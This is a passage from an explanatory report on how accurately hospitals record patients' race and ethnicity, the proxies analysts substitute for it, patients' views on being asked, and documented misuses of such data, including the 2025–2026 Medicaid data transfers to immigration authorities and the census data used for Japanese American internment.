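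Sampling works worst for the smallest groups. Sarkar and colleagues left Native Americans out of their analysis because there were too few, with 946 admissions in the data from 208 hospitals and 57 in the data from Boston. At the overall death rates, those admissions would include about 80 deaths in the larger database and 6 in the Boston one. Even if all 208 hospitals had recorded race perfectly, the margin of error for Native Americans in the larger database would have been above 20%, and sampling one patient in five would have raised it to about 50%.

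## How accurately race is recorded, and what can stand in for it

Even a complete record of race is useful for an audit only if the entries are right. Researchers check them by comparing a patient's entries from different visits with each other or with the patient's own answer. Comparing visits needs only the hospital's own data, so it can cover hundreds of thousands of people, but it misses any mistake that a clerk makes once and the computer copies to every later visit. Comparing entries with patients' answers catches those mistakes, but someone has to collect the answers.

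### Entries that change between visits

Salhi, Macy and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity*, compared the race and ethnicity entries from emergency departments at 42 Michigan hospitals between December 2018 and November 2021 for everyone with at least two visits to the same hospital or health system. The entries differed for 1.7% of 403,587 adults and 7.0% of 121,839 children.

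The paper also reports that, of the children with conflicting entries, 25.8% were Black according to their first entry. University of Michigan's press release *Same ER. Same patient. Different visit. Different race and ethnicity?* misreports this figure, saying that nearly 26% of adults first registered as Black had a different entry at their second visit. The actual rate for each group is the number of conflicting entries divided by the number of patients in that group.

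| Entry at first visit | Patients | Share with conflicting entries |
|---|---|---|
| White adults | 276,664 | 0.8% |
| "Other" adults | 10,223 | 15% |
| Multiracial adults | 3,260 | 38% |
| Black children | 43,399 | 5% |
| "Other" children | 14,961 | 22% |

The low overall rate for adults is weak evidence of accuracy, because staff may simply keep the old entry.

### Records compared with patients' own answers

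In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (2024), Freed, Bogan and colleagues asked the parents of 4,333 children at three Michigan health systems to choose their child's race from the same options the hospital's software offered. The race in the hospital's records exactly matched the parents' answers for 41 to 78% of children, depending on the system. They then merged the options into five or six broad groups and assigned each child with several races to one minority group, which raised agreement to between 79 and 88%. The table combines the results for the three systems.

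| Group, according to the parent | Children | Share whom the hospital recorded in that group | Share of the hospital's entries for that group that parents confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,211 | 90% | 92% |
| Black | 1,464 | 87% | 97% |
| Asian | 228 | 65% | 94% |
| Middle Eastern (two systems) | 113 | 38% | 83% |
| American Indian or Pacific Islander | 65 | 25% | 67% |
| Hispanic (a separate question) | 583 | 64% | 88% |

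Almost every child recorded as Black was Black according to the parent, but the hospitals did not record many other Black children as Black. The worst of the three systems missed 77 of 265 Black children, 60 of whom were recorded as "other" or had no entry. An audit of the children recorded as Black would therefore leave out many Black children.

Accuracy also depends on how carefully an organisation collects different people's details. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* compared US military health records with questionnaire answers. The records were correct for 93% of White service members and retirees. Among dependants, they were correct for at most 55% of any racial or ethnic group and only 13% of Hispanic people, partly because many entries were blank.

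The largest comparison, *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026), linked 5.86 million patients of American primary-care practices to their answers in Census Bureau surveys. The practices had no race or ethnicity recorded for 19.3% of the patients. This information was missing more often for Asian patients (35.2%) and for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders (39.1%) than for White patients (17.7%). Where both sources had an entry, they disagreed 8.0% of the time.

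Much of the disagreement between census and practice records probably comes from forms that did not let patients choose more than one race. Of the patients whom the census recorded as multiracial but whose practice recorded a single race, 86% attended large practices that had recorded no multiracial patients. If the forms are the cause, training the clerks would not help.

Census answers are an imperfect standard too. Ouyang and colleagues found that 5.1% of people had different entries in two Census Bureau surveys taken a few years apart. One member of a household usually answers for everyone, and some people change how they identify. Even if a hospital recorded every patient's answer correctly, its records would still differ from the census for some patients.

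### Patients with no recorded race

Researchers often leave out patients whose race is unknown, which is safe only if those patients resemble the rest. In English emergency departments, the two groups differ in how urgently they needed care. Dean and Ruddle (2026), in *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*, analysed 24 million records, of which 14.9% had no usable ethnicity. The share was 19.1% among patients with minor conditions and 10.8% among those who needed very urgent care. The site a patient attended was the best predictor of a missing ethnicity, so the remedy is mainly to improve how particular sites collect the data.

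In intensive care, patients whose race is unknown tend to be sicker. Edhi, Haddad and colleagues studied 38,578 patients in *Impact of Unknown Race/Ethnicity on Mortality and Use of Machine Learning* (2025), and race was unknown for 12.6% of them. After adjustment for other differences, their death rate over 90 days was 38% higher than that of the other patients. A model that predicted deaths also gave more false alarms for them. But in *Association of race/ethnicity with mortality in patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, 23.5% of patients of unknown race died, compared with 25.1% of all patients.

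Missing entries can also make groups appear to differ when they do not. *Lifetime risk of being diagnosed with, or dying from, prostate cancer* reports that in England between 2008 and 2010, ethnicity was unknown for 25.8% of new cases but only 4.6% of deaths from the disease. Many men with prostate cancer are never admitted to hospital, where staff would record their ethnicity, but most who die of it have been admitted. There were 24 deaths for every 100 new cases, but excluding everyone of unknown ethnicity raises that figure to 31. Prostate cancer would therefore appear deadlier than it is in an ethnic group whose entries are often missing at diagnosis.

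### How recording errors affect a model and an audit

In the earlier hypothetical population, the 8,000 people in group A have a risk of 6% and the 2,000 in group B have a risk of 12%. Suppose clerks record a tenth of group B, 200 people, as A. If these 200 are typical of their group, 24 of them will have the outcome. The 8,200 people recorded as A will then have 480 + 24 = 504 outcomes, a risk of 6.1%. The 1,800 people still recorded as B will still have a risk of 12%.

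A race-aware model trained on these records is accurate for the 1,800 but underestimates the risk of the other 200 by about half. If doctors treat people with a risk of at least 7.5%, those 200 go untreated, and the gain from using race falls from 90 units to 81.

The audit is hardly affected. If $m$ is the share of group B recorded as A, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the true sizes of the groups, random errors change the measured gap in risk to

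$$(r_B-r_A)\times\frac{N_A}{N_A+mN_B}$$

Here the gap shrinks from 6 points to 5.9. If the sizes were reversed, with 2,000 people in A and 8,000 in B, it would shrink to 4.3, because the 800 misrecorded people would make up more than a quarter of everyone recorded as A. Misrecording people from other groups therefore distorts the figures for small groups the most. According to Ouyang and colleagues' counts, only about 18% of the patients whom practices recorded as Pacific Islanders were also recorded that way in the census. Type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common among Pacific Islanders than among White patients according to the practices' entries, but 5.5 points more common according to the census answers, which also covered patients with no practice entry.

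Errors do more damage when they depend on how ill the patient is. For example, a clerk might guess the race of unconscious patients and ask everyone else. The table shows what happens if the 200 misrecorded people have a risk of 30% or 3% instead of 12%, while group B's overall risk stays at 12%. The last two columns show an audit of a race-blind model that gives everyone a risk of 7.2%.

| Who is misrecorded | Measured risk, A | Measured risk, B | Gap (points) | Observed ÷ expected, A | Observed ÷ expected, B |
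|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.0% | 12.0% | 6.0 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Typical members of B | 6.1% | 12.0% | 5.9 | 0.85 | 1.67 |
| Sicker members of B | 6.6% | 10.0% | 3.4 | 0.91 | 1.39 |
| Healthier members of B | 5.9% | 13.0% | 7.1 | 0.82 | 1.81 |

If the clerks misrecord the race of the sicker patients, the audit finds little more than half of the real gap. A race-aware model trained on the same records would look perfectly calibrated in both recorded groups, because the audit would use the same incorrect records. To detect the errors, the hospital would have to ask a sample of patients their race, including the sickest or their relatives, and compare the answers with the records.

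### What broad categories hide

An accurate entry can still be too broad. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) used data from 418,000 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department, where patients could describe themselves as, for example, "Asian" or "Asian – Chinese". These detailed answers let the researchers divide four broad groups into 26 smaller ones. They trained models to predict three outcomes: admission, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return to the department within 72 hours.

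They measured each model's performance in four ways, including AUC and the false-negative rate. For each measure, they compared the spread across the four broad groups with the average spread across the detailed groups within a broad group. The spread within broad groups was larger in 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure. For example, the hospital counts Brazilian patients as White, but the models performed worse for them than for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes.

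Small groups give noisy results, which could exaggerate the variation among the detailed groups. Movva and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the broad groups cut down to the same average size as the detailed ones, and the result held. The study is good evidence that an audit by broad group can miss large errors, though the particular groups affected may differ outside Boston. Most patients, including 92% of White patients and 83% of Black patients, chose only a broad category. The researchers had to treat those patients as a separate "detailed" group within each category.

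More detailed categories have drawbacks. Only 250 patients in the Boston data described themselves as Cuban, far too few for an audit of deaths. Freed and colleagues also warn that longer lists of options create more opportunities for error. But a hospital can merge detailed groups for analysis, and it cannot later split a broad one. In the study by Freed and colleagues, the system with 49 options for race reached 82% agreement after merging, slightly better than the 79% at the system with six.

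Since 2014, New York has encouraged hospitals to record detailed groups, such as Filipino or Puerto Rican, for Asian, Pacific Islander and Hispanic patients. Charleen Hsuan of Penn State and colleagues examined the results for 2016 to 2022 in *provision of disaggregated race and ethnicity information* (2025). More than 70% of hospitals complied, and 42% of the answers from Asian patients included a detailed group. The state had not encouraged hospitals to record detailed groups for Black patients, and 0.1% of their answers included one.

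The evidence is mixed on Hsuan and colleagues' conclusion that patients will name a detailed group when prompted. The hospitals that recorded detailed groups handled about 92% of Asian patients' visits, so even at those hospitals, more than half of these patients' answers did not include one. The data do not show whether those patients declined or were not asked. At the one hospital that recorded detailed groups for Native Americans, 96% of their answers included one.

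Massachusetts has required detailed race and ethnicity data since 2007, and hospitals there have used the data. *Responses of Massachusetts hospitals to a state mandate* describes one hospital that compared outcomes for African Americans, Afro-Caribbeans and African immigrants, all of whom it had previously recorded as Black.

### Asking patients and disclosing the source

Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, propose changes for both hospitals and developers. Hospitals should let patients report their own race and ethnicity, if possible on a form before the visit, and explain that the data are used to monitor and improve care. They should train everyone who collects or handles the answers and give staff a script. If a patient is uncomfortable answering a clerk, a doctor or nurse could ask instead. Hospitals should also follow up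 on missing answers and check their list of racial and ethnic groups against the local population every year.

These steps address the errors described above, especially guessing by clerks and blank entries, but Tsalidis and colleagues know of no publicly available training programme that a hospital could adopt. Software can also be an obstacle. *IDEAL* describes a New York hospital system that began with 67 candidate groups but had to shorten the list, partly because its software could not show follow-up questions based on the previous answer.

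Developers should attach a statement to every medical AI model that used race or ethnicity data. The statement would either name the source of the data and describe how it collected them, or admit that the developers do not know and cannot vouch for the data's quality. Tsalidis and colleagues expect many developers to choose the admission at first, but hope that buyers and regulators will come to prefer models with a known source. Disclosure does not correct the data, but it takes little effort and would let a hospital see, for example, that a model was trained on clerks' guesses while the hospital's own records contain patients' answers.

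### Race estimated from a name and address

When nobody has asked, analysts in the United States often use imputed race, an estimate from other data. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For each surname $s$, census tables give the share of its bearers in each racial group $r$. The method multiplies that share by the proportion of the group's national population that lives in the patient's area $g$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

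$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(g\mid r')}$$

Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White. A patient with that surname lives in a district that is home to 0.02% of Black Americans and 0.005% of White Americans, a ratio of four to one, so the estimated probability that the patient is Black is 80%. If the two percentages were reversed, it would be 20%. In a real example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), a person with the surname Diaz in ZIP code 90403 has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being White.

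*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) states the method's main assumption, that surname and place of residence are unrelated within each racial group. This assumption often fails. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points out that a woman who takes her husband's name gets an estimate based on his race. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census tables leave out many rare surnames common among minorities.

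*STRATA* (2025) cites a test on Florida voters in which the method was right for about 85% of people, but says that it often labels members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025), a version that also uses first names had an AUC of 0.94 for Hispanic patients but only 0.68 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Edhi and colleagues instead used a language model to look for race in the discharge notes of patients with no recorded race. It could identify race for only 10% of them, with nearly 80% accuracy.

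These errors are not random, so they can exaggerate a gap as well as hide it. Suppose a hospital has 4,000 White patients, 8% of whom die, and 1,000 Black patients. Of the Black patients, 600 live in mostly Black districts, where 15% of them die, and 400 live elsewhere, where 10% die. Black patients' real death rate is 13%, so the gap is 5 points. If the method labels only the 600 as Black and counts the 400 as White, the measured rates are 15% and 8.2%, and the gap grows to 6.8 points because it mixes the effect of race with the effect of the district.

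Analysts can reduce this problem by keeping the probabilities instead of assigning everyone their most likely race. *ℓBISG* (2026) mathematically derives the bias that such assignment introduces. But errors in the surname tables and failures of the assumption still affect the probabilities. *STRATA* reports that imputed race has distorted measured gaps in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%.

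Imputed race is therefore a poor model input. Developers who want the information in an address can use neighbourhood data directly, and the surname adds only a guess that the patient could correct by answering one question. In an audit, imputed race can give a hospital without race data a rough first estimate for large groups with distinctive surnames, provided the hospital checks the estimates against a sample of patients' own answers. It cannot replace recorded race for Native Americans or multiracial patients. Imputation also still depends on collecting race, because the tables it uses come from a census that asks about it. European countries whose censuses do not ask about ethnicity have no such tables.

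### Measuring what race stands for

Another alternative is to measure the causes of risk that race stands in for. Siddique, Evans and colleagues developed a list of questions for judging whether a model is biased (*Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, 2023). One draft question asked whether the developers had avoided using race in place of a biological or social factor that they could measure more accurately. The nine experts who rated the questions disagreed more about this one than about any other.

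Their disagreement is understandable, because results differ between models. Neighbourhood and clinical data seemed to make race unnecessary in the heart failure models described earlier, but income and insurance did not in the diabetes models. Income at one time is a crude measure of a person's circumstances over a lifetime. A deprivation index is cruder, because a doctor and a cleaner who live on the same street get the same value.

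Genetic ancestry, estimated from DNA, describes where a person's ancestors lived more precisely than race does. It could replace race as an input when inherited differences cause the gap in risk between groups. If researchers know which gene is responsible, testing for that gene is better still. American states, for instance, screen every newborn for sickle-cell disease instead of deciding whom to test by race.

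Genetic ancestry is a weak substitute when the gap has social causes. In the Boston data, Black patients who described themselves as African, Caribbean or Cape Verdean had fewer chronic illnesses than those who gave only the broad category. Movva and colleagues suggest that many in the first group were immigrants, who tend to be healthier than Black people born in the United States. Asking patients their country of birth would identify that difference more directly than testing their DNA.

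None of these measures can replace race in an audit. An audit by income shows whether a model works poorly for poor patients, but it would miss a model that works poorly for Black patients at every income. An audit by ancestry would also miss the problem if doctors take Black patients' complaints less seriously, because doctors respond to a patient's appearance, speech and name.

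## What patients say, and how such data have been misused

Accurate race data depend on patients being willing to report their race. Researchers have asked patients both whether a calculator should use race and whether a hospital should record it. A patient can accept a calculator that uses race and still dislike telling a hospital clerk their race.

### Race in a calculator

In January 2026, *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* (Adibi, Le and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Quotas kept the sample roughly balanced between men and women and across ten racial and ethnic groups. One question asked how comfortable respondents would be with a cancer risk calculator using various facts about them.

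About 75% of patients were comfortable with the use of race or ethnicity, and 13% were uncomfortable. For a postal code, the figures were 47% and 33%. Some developers replace race with data on a patient's neighbourhood, such as the optional deprivation index in PREVENT, but many patients seem to find this substitute more objectionable.

Respondents also compared versions of the lung, kidney and heart equations with and without race. Depending on the equation, 40% to 48% preferred the version with race and 17% to 28% preferred the one without. Only 13% agreed that doctors should never use race or ethnicity. However, many did not feel well represented by the categories, from 22% for the fracture equations to 43% for the heart equations.

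Adibi, Le and colleagues report the same pattern across countries and racial groups, and among people who had experienced racism in health care. With about 100 people in each racial group, the margin of error for one group is around 9 percentage points, so the survey could have missed moderate differences between groups. The team released its data, but according to *Replication Dataset*, participants did not consent to further studies, so other researchers may use the answers only to check the published results.

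The sample's main weakness is that people chose to join the panel. People who regularly answer personal questions for money probably mind such questions less than others do. Half of the respondents were 32 or younger, and few people that age need a kidney transplant or have had a doctor calculate their heart risk. Quotas for race and sex do not correct either problem.

Diao and colleagues' survey of 1,750 American adults avoids some of these problems because its sample was nationally representative. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that 80% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20% wanted race left out. The wording favours the first answer, since few patients want their doctor to ignore information. But the wording would need to have changed a great many answers to reverse a four-to-one majority.

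Lung specialists, by contrast, mostly favour the race-averaged lung equation. In a survey of 66 of them, also cited by Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 64% recommended it and 9% recommended the race-specific one. Among the public, 28% preferred the race-averaged equation and 40% the race-specific one. Specialists are more likely to know how the old equations were developed, while patients may assume that an equation with more information about them is more accurate. The public's preference is therefore weak evidence about which lung equation is right, but it is evidence against the claim that patients in general want race removed.

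### Being asked at registration

In 2005, David Baker of Northwestern University and colleagues published one of two older American surveys about recording race. It covered 220 patients at a general medical practice. About 80% agreed that health care providers should collect patients' race and ethnicity. But 58% worried that someone could use the information to discriminate against patients, and 28% were uncomfortable giving their own race to a clerk. Discomfort was more common among minority patients, whose answers matter most for an audit.

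Baker and colleagues found similar results in a larger telephone survey of Californians in 2007. About 88% agreed that hospitals and clinics should collect the data and use them to monitor disparities, while 46% worried that the information could be used to discriminate against them. Seventeen per cent were uncomfortable reporting their race, and 36% of Hispanic respondents were uncomfortable reporting how well they spoke English, so questions about language can be as sensitive as questions about race.

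Both surveys tested whether it helps to tell patients how the data will be used. In the first, patients' comfort rose most when they heard that the practice would use the data to check that everyone received good care. In the second, every explanation helped modestly, and telling patients that the data would be used to train staff helped most. In the multinational survey, 88% said they would be comfortable with race in an algorithm if their clinician explained why it was included.

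These are good reasons to explain the question, but they do not show that an explanation leads more patients to answer it. Respondents said how they would feel, and nobody counted completed forms. A hospital could test this cheaply by using a form with an explanation at half of its registration desks and a form without one at the rest, then comparing the share of blank answers in each racial group.

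Events since 2025 have also made the older figures a less reliable guide to how patients feel now. Patients have less reason to trust a hospital's assurance that it will use the data only to improve care once the government has broken a similar promise.

### The Medicaid transfers

Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, covers about 79 million people. The states help to run it and send their enrollees' records, including race and ethnicity, to CMS. CMS used to assure applicants that it would not use their information for immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, also had a policy against using the information for that purpose, dating from at least 2013.

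In June 2025, CMS gave the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, data on enrollees in California, Illinois, Washington state and Washington, D.C. The files contained names, addresses, Social Security numbers and insurance claims, according to Fortune (2025). CMS officials had objected in a memo that the transfer would violate the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act. The journalist Joseph Cox writes that two advisers to the health secretary ordered the transfer anyway and gave the officials 54 minutes to comply.

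A formal agreement followed on 14 July, two days before CMS stopped asking kidney patients about their race. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the agreement would let ICE use the data of all 79 million enrollees, including home addresses and ethnicities, to find immigrants. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026) lists the fields: name, address, Medicaid number, Social Security number, date of birth, sex, phone number, locality, ethnicity and race. The agreement also mentioned bank accounts and internet addresses, and did not clearly limit ICE to the records of noncitizens.

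Ethnicity and race were therefore among the fields CMS agreed to share. The agreement does not prove that ICE received these data or used them to choose whom to arrest. The agencies have been slow to disclose what they sent. In April 2026 the National Health Law Program (2026), an advocacy group, sued them for failing to hand over records about the data sharing.

The states had sued on 1 July 2025, and the Oregon Department of Justice's *Improper Sharing of Medicaid Data with ICE* lists the main rulings up to the following April. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily barred the sharing of those states' data. He found that the agencies had abandoned a long-standing policy without a reasoned explanation, but not that such sharing is always illegal. The agencies then provided an explanation, and in December he let part of the plan go ahead.

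The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) relied on an immigration statute that requires federal agencies to hand over information about the identity and location of noncitizens. The order allows CMS to share a person's citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number only if the person is in the country unlawfully. It does not allow CMS to share race or ethnicity. If CMS cannot separate these people's records from those of citizens and legal residents, it may not share them.

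The injunction protects people in 22 states. Texas and Florida, which have large immigrant populations, are not among them, so the injunction does not stop CMS from sharing data on the race and ethnicity of people who live there.

CMS soon broke the order. In January 2026 it sent ICE a file with data on millions of people, many of them in the country legally. A separate file on refugees in Minnesota included US citizens. KFF had warned that month that compliance might be impossible, because the version of the database that researchers can see has no code for people who are in the country unlawfully. The closest category, people whose Medicaid covers only emergency care, also includes many legal immigrants. According to *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (State of California et al., 2026), the government eventually explained that CMS had sent the data of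 everyone listed in the database as a noncitizen.

In February, the government told the states that ICE had not loaded the data into any system its officers used, and in March it promised to delete the file. At a hearing on 30 April, it agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). In late May, Chhabria ordered a temporary halt to the sharing.

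ICE had difficulty deleting every copy of the file. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports, citing court filings from July, that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the same file a second time. ICE deleted it, then searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had copies of the first one. ICE had also sent the data to Palantir, a data analytics company, over a chat program. Palantir said the data had been purged. An ICE official conceded that it was technically difficult to be sure ICE had found every version of the file.

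In September, Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the data of people with valid visas. Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* adds that he told the two sides to agree on protections for others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that in a related case that month, a New York judge let the health department proceed with a plan to share aid recipients' data with other agencies, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm.

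States can share such data too. ABC News' *Judge blocks Tennessee from reporting sick children to immigration authorities, for now* (2026) reports a temporary order protecting hundreds of sick and disabled immigrant children in a state health programme.

It is less clear how often ICE has used Medicaid data to arrest anyone. Palantir's ELITE app shows officers the addresses of people who may be subject to deportation, and Fortune (2026) cites a report that the app uses Medicaid data to estimate how likely an address is to be current. The government's assurance in February concerned the data ICE had requested under the new policy. The states objected that the promise to delete did not cover anything ICE might have received before the December order, such as the June 2025 files.

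The evidence for this first harm, disclosure to the state, is very strong because the government has admitted much of it in court, but there is only weak evidence that the race field contributed to any arrest.

### Whether people avoid care

Fear of disclosure can damage patients' health even if immigration officers never see their data. In a 2025 survey by KFF and the *New York Times*, 51% of immigrant adults were somewhat or very concerned that health officials or providers might share their information with immigration authorities. Fourteen per cent, and 48% of those who were probably undocumented, said that they or a relative had avoided medical care since January 2025 because of immigration-related worries.

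The survey took place before CMS announced its new policy in November 2025, so the figures may now be higher. They do not isolate the effect of sharing data, because the government had also increased arrests and withdrawn a policy that limited enforcement in hospitals. Fear of meeting an officer in the waiting room could keep someone at home even if Medicaid's records were secure. The 14% is also based on what people reported about themselves and their relatives, not on a count of missed appointments.

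Better evidence comes from Secure Communities, an earlier programme that ICE introduced gradually between 2008 and 2014. Under it, ICE checked the immigration status of everyone whom local police arrested. The economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang used the gradual introduction to measure the programme's effect. Where it was in force, fewer Hispanic citizens signed up for food assistance and for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, especially in households that also included noncitizens. Citizens cannot be deported, so they were probably afraid for relatives or neighbours. The programme shared fingerprints rather than health records, but its effect shows that fear of enforcement can change the behaviour even of people whom the policy does not target.

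To test whether the Medicaid transfers had a similar effect, researchers could compare enrolment, and the share of blank answers to the race question, before and after June 2025. They could also compare the 22 states covered by the court order with the rest, but people may not know whether the order covers their state, and the January transfer showed that it did not reliably protect them. Both comparisons will also be delayed, because researchers receive Medicaid data almost two years late. Answers given in 2026 will reach them in about 2028.

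Enrolment will be hard to interpret by then because eligibility has changed. *US Poised To Boot Legal Immigrants From Medicaid* (Galewitz, Jones and Boyd-Barrett, 2026) reports that refugees and some other legal immigrants began to lose coverage on 1 October 2026. Blank answers among people who remain eligible would be a clearer measure.

The 14% of immigrants who reported avoiding care did so because they feared deportation. Their avoidance should not be counted as a harm of using race in a heart calculator, since removing race from the calculator would not bring them back to care.

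### The census and Japanese Americans

The best-known American misuse of race data came from the census. The 1940 census recorded everyone's "color or race", with Japanese as one of the answers. Within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau began publishing counts of Japanese Americans by area. In early 1942 it gave the army counts for areas as small as a city block. The army used these counts to plan the removal of more than 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry, about two thirds of them US citizens, from the West Coast to detention camps.

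Those counts contained no names, so the bureau could say it had kept individual answers confidential. A law passed in March 1942 then suspended that confidentiality for the war. For decades the bureau denied that it had released names and addresses, although its director apologised in 2000 for its part in the internment. In 2007 the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer reported finding records showing that in 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area.

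Anonymous counts did more damage here than the list of names, because the army wanted to remove an entire group and needed to know where its members lived. A hospital's promise to release only statistics would not prevent this kind of harm. The case also shows that a later government can change the law under which people gave their answers.

The Dutch population register recorded religion along with names and addresses, and the German occupiers used it to find Jews during the Second World War. About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were murdered, compared with about a quarter of those in France. Historians also attribute the difference to the form of the occupation and the chances of escape, so nobody can say how many deaths the register caused. This history helps explain why many Europeans distrust official records of ethnicity.

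### Hospitals, insurers and researchers

Private companies and institutions have also used information about race against people. For much of the twentieth century, American life insurers used customers' recorded race to set prices, charging Black customers more than White customers for small burial policies. Some of those policies were still in force in 2000, when one insurer, American General, agreed to a $206 million settlement.

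In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood to Arizona State University researchers for what they understood to be a study of diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancient migrations, and the migration findings contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. The university paid $700,000 in 2010 and returned the samples. The research could harm the tribe without anyone tracing a record to a named person, because the findings concerned all its members.

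In 1989, a public hospital in Charleston, South Carolina, began testing some pregnant patients for cocaine and reporting positive results to the police. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that such tests were unconstitutional if the women had not consented. Of the 30 women arrested, 29 were Black. Records of race allow outsiders to see whom such a policy affects, though the hospital and police could have carried it out without them.

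These cases prove that misuse happens, but they don't show how common it is. They became public because someone sued, and other cases may never have come to light.

### Finding people in anonymous records

Researchers usually receive hospital data without names, but someone who already knows a few facts about a patient may still be able to identify that patient's record. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard University tested this on Washington state hospital records, which anyone could buy. She took 81 news stories about people who had gone to hospital, for example after a crash, and matched 35 of them to one record each.

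Including race in the data makes patients from small groups easier to identify. Suppose a postal district has 10,000 residents and the data give each patient's sex, year of birth and race. About 62 residents share any given sex and year of birth. If 80% of the district is White, a White patient is one of about 50 people who fit the description. If 1% is Korean, a Korean patient shares the description with fewer than one other person on average, and has a slightly better than even chance of being the only one who fits it.

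So the patients for whom an audit is hardest are also the easiest to identify, and more detailed ethnic categories make both problems worse. Sweeney's study is good evidence that patients can be re-identified. The evidence that anyone has used re-identification to harm patients because of their race is much weaker, perhaps because someone who wanted such information could usually get it more easily from a data breach or a careless employee.

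### Staff who see the field

A third fear is that doctors and nurses will treat patients worse if they see the patients' race on the screen. Experiments support part of this fear. In 1999, Kevin Schulman and colleagues showed 720 doctors videos of actors describing chest pain from the same script. The doctors referred 91% of the White patients and 85% of the Black patients for a heart examination.

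Those doctors saw and heard the patient, as most doctors do. The experiment is evidence that race affects treatment, but not that the race field does, and doctors would still see the patient if the field were deleted. The field could matter more when staff decide without meeting the patient. A radiologist reading a scan, an insurer's reviewer and a committee choosing candidates for surgery may learn a patient's race only from the record. Hospitals could test this by keeping the field in the database but hiding it from a random half of such staff, then comparing the two groups' decisions.

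### The belief that race is biology

The fourth harm is that recording race, or putting it in an equation, may lead people to believe that racial groups differ by nature. The history of lung measurement partly supports this fear. Adibi and Sadatsafavi recount how the plantation physician Samuel Cartwright claimed a 20% "deficiency" in Black people's lungs. After the Civil War, a study of Union soldiers reported a smaller gap, of 4 to 12%, and Charles Darwin used its data to argue for racial differences. In 1974, researchers who had compared Black and White asbestos workers proposed a correction factor of 1.132 and attributed the gap to differences in build. Each number made the next user's claim seem more credible, although none showed why the gap existed.

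False beliefs about race can also affect care today. In 2016, Kelly Hoffman and colleagues asked 222 White medical students and junior doctors about supposed biological differences, such as whether Black people have thicker skin. About half endorsed at least one false statement. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower than a White patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations for the Black patient.

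This is fairly strong evidence that the belief exists and does harm, but it does not show where the belief comes from, because nobody in the experiment was assigned to use or avoid an equation with a race term. A race term probably contributes more to the belief than a question about race at registration does, because it presents race as a cause of the result, next to age and blood pressure. An audit may even weaken the belief if it shows that unequal treatment explains a gap between groups, but a table of death rates by race, printed without explanation, could reinforce it.

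### Would leaving out race protect anyone?

Defenders of recording race reply that omitting it protects patients little, because hospitals already hold their names, addresses and languages, which reveal much the same information. This is largely right for the Medicaid transfers. The court left out race but permitted the transfer of addresses, citizenship and immigration status, which are enough for an agency to identify people to deport and for officers to find them.

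The reply is weaker when a government is looking for a whole group. Suppose a health system has 100,000 patients, 2,000 of them from a small minority. Software that guesses ethnicity from names and addresses flags 80% of the minority and 5% of everyone else, producing a list of 6,500 people, only a quarter of whom belong to the group. If the health system has instead recorded ethnicity correctly for 80% of the minority and wrongly entered 1 in 1,000 of its other patients as members, its records produce a list of about 1,700 people, 94% of whom belong to the group.

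A race and ethnicity field also adds more information for some groups than for others. Many Vietnamese and Japanese surnames indicate a person's ethnicity fairly well, but many Black and Native American people share surnames with White people. Country of birth can't replace the field either, since most of the Japanese Americans sent to camps during the Second World War were born in the United States.

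The reply can also be used against those who make it, because if names and addresses revealed ethnicity accurately, hospitals could use them for audits without asking patients. But such guesses are often too inaccurate for audits, as the previous section explained. A persecutor can tolerate more errors than an auditor, because wrong guesses do not harm the persecutor. Leaving out race therefore removes most of an audit's value but only part of a hostile government's ability to find people.

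That difference is a stronger reason to record race where officials obey the law than where they do not. An American hospital deciding now has to consider that CMS broke a court order within weeks and could not keep track of copies of the data. For undocumented patients, however, records of immigration status and address are more dangerous than records of race, so a hospital that stops asking about race but still notes a patient's visa leaves the greater risk in place.

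## What the law allows, and how the data can be protected

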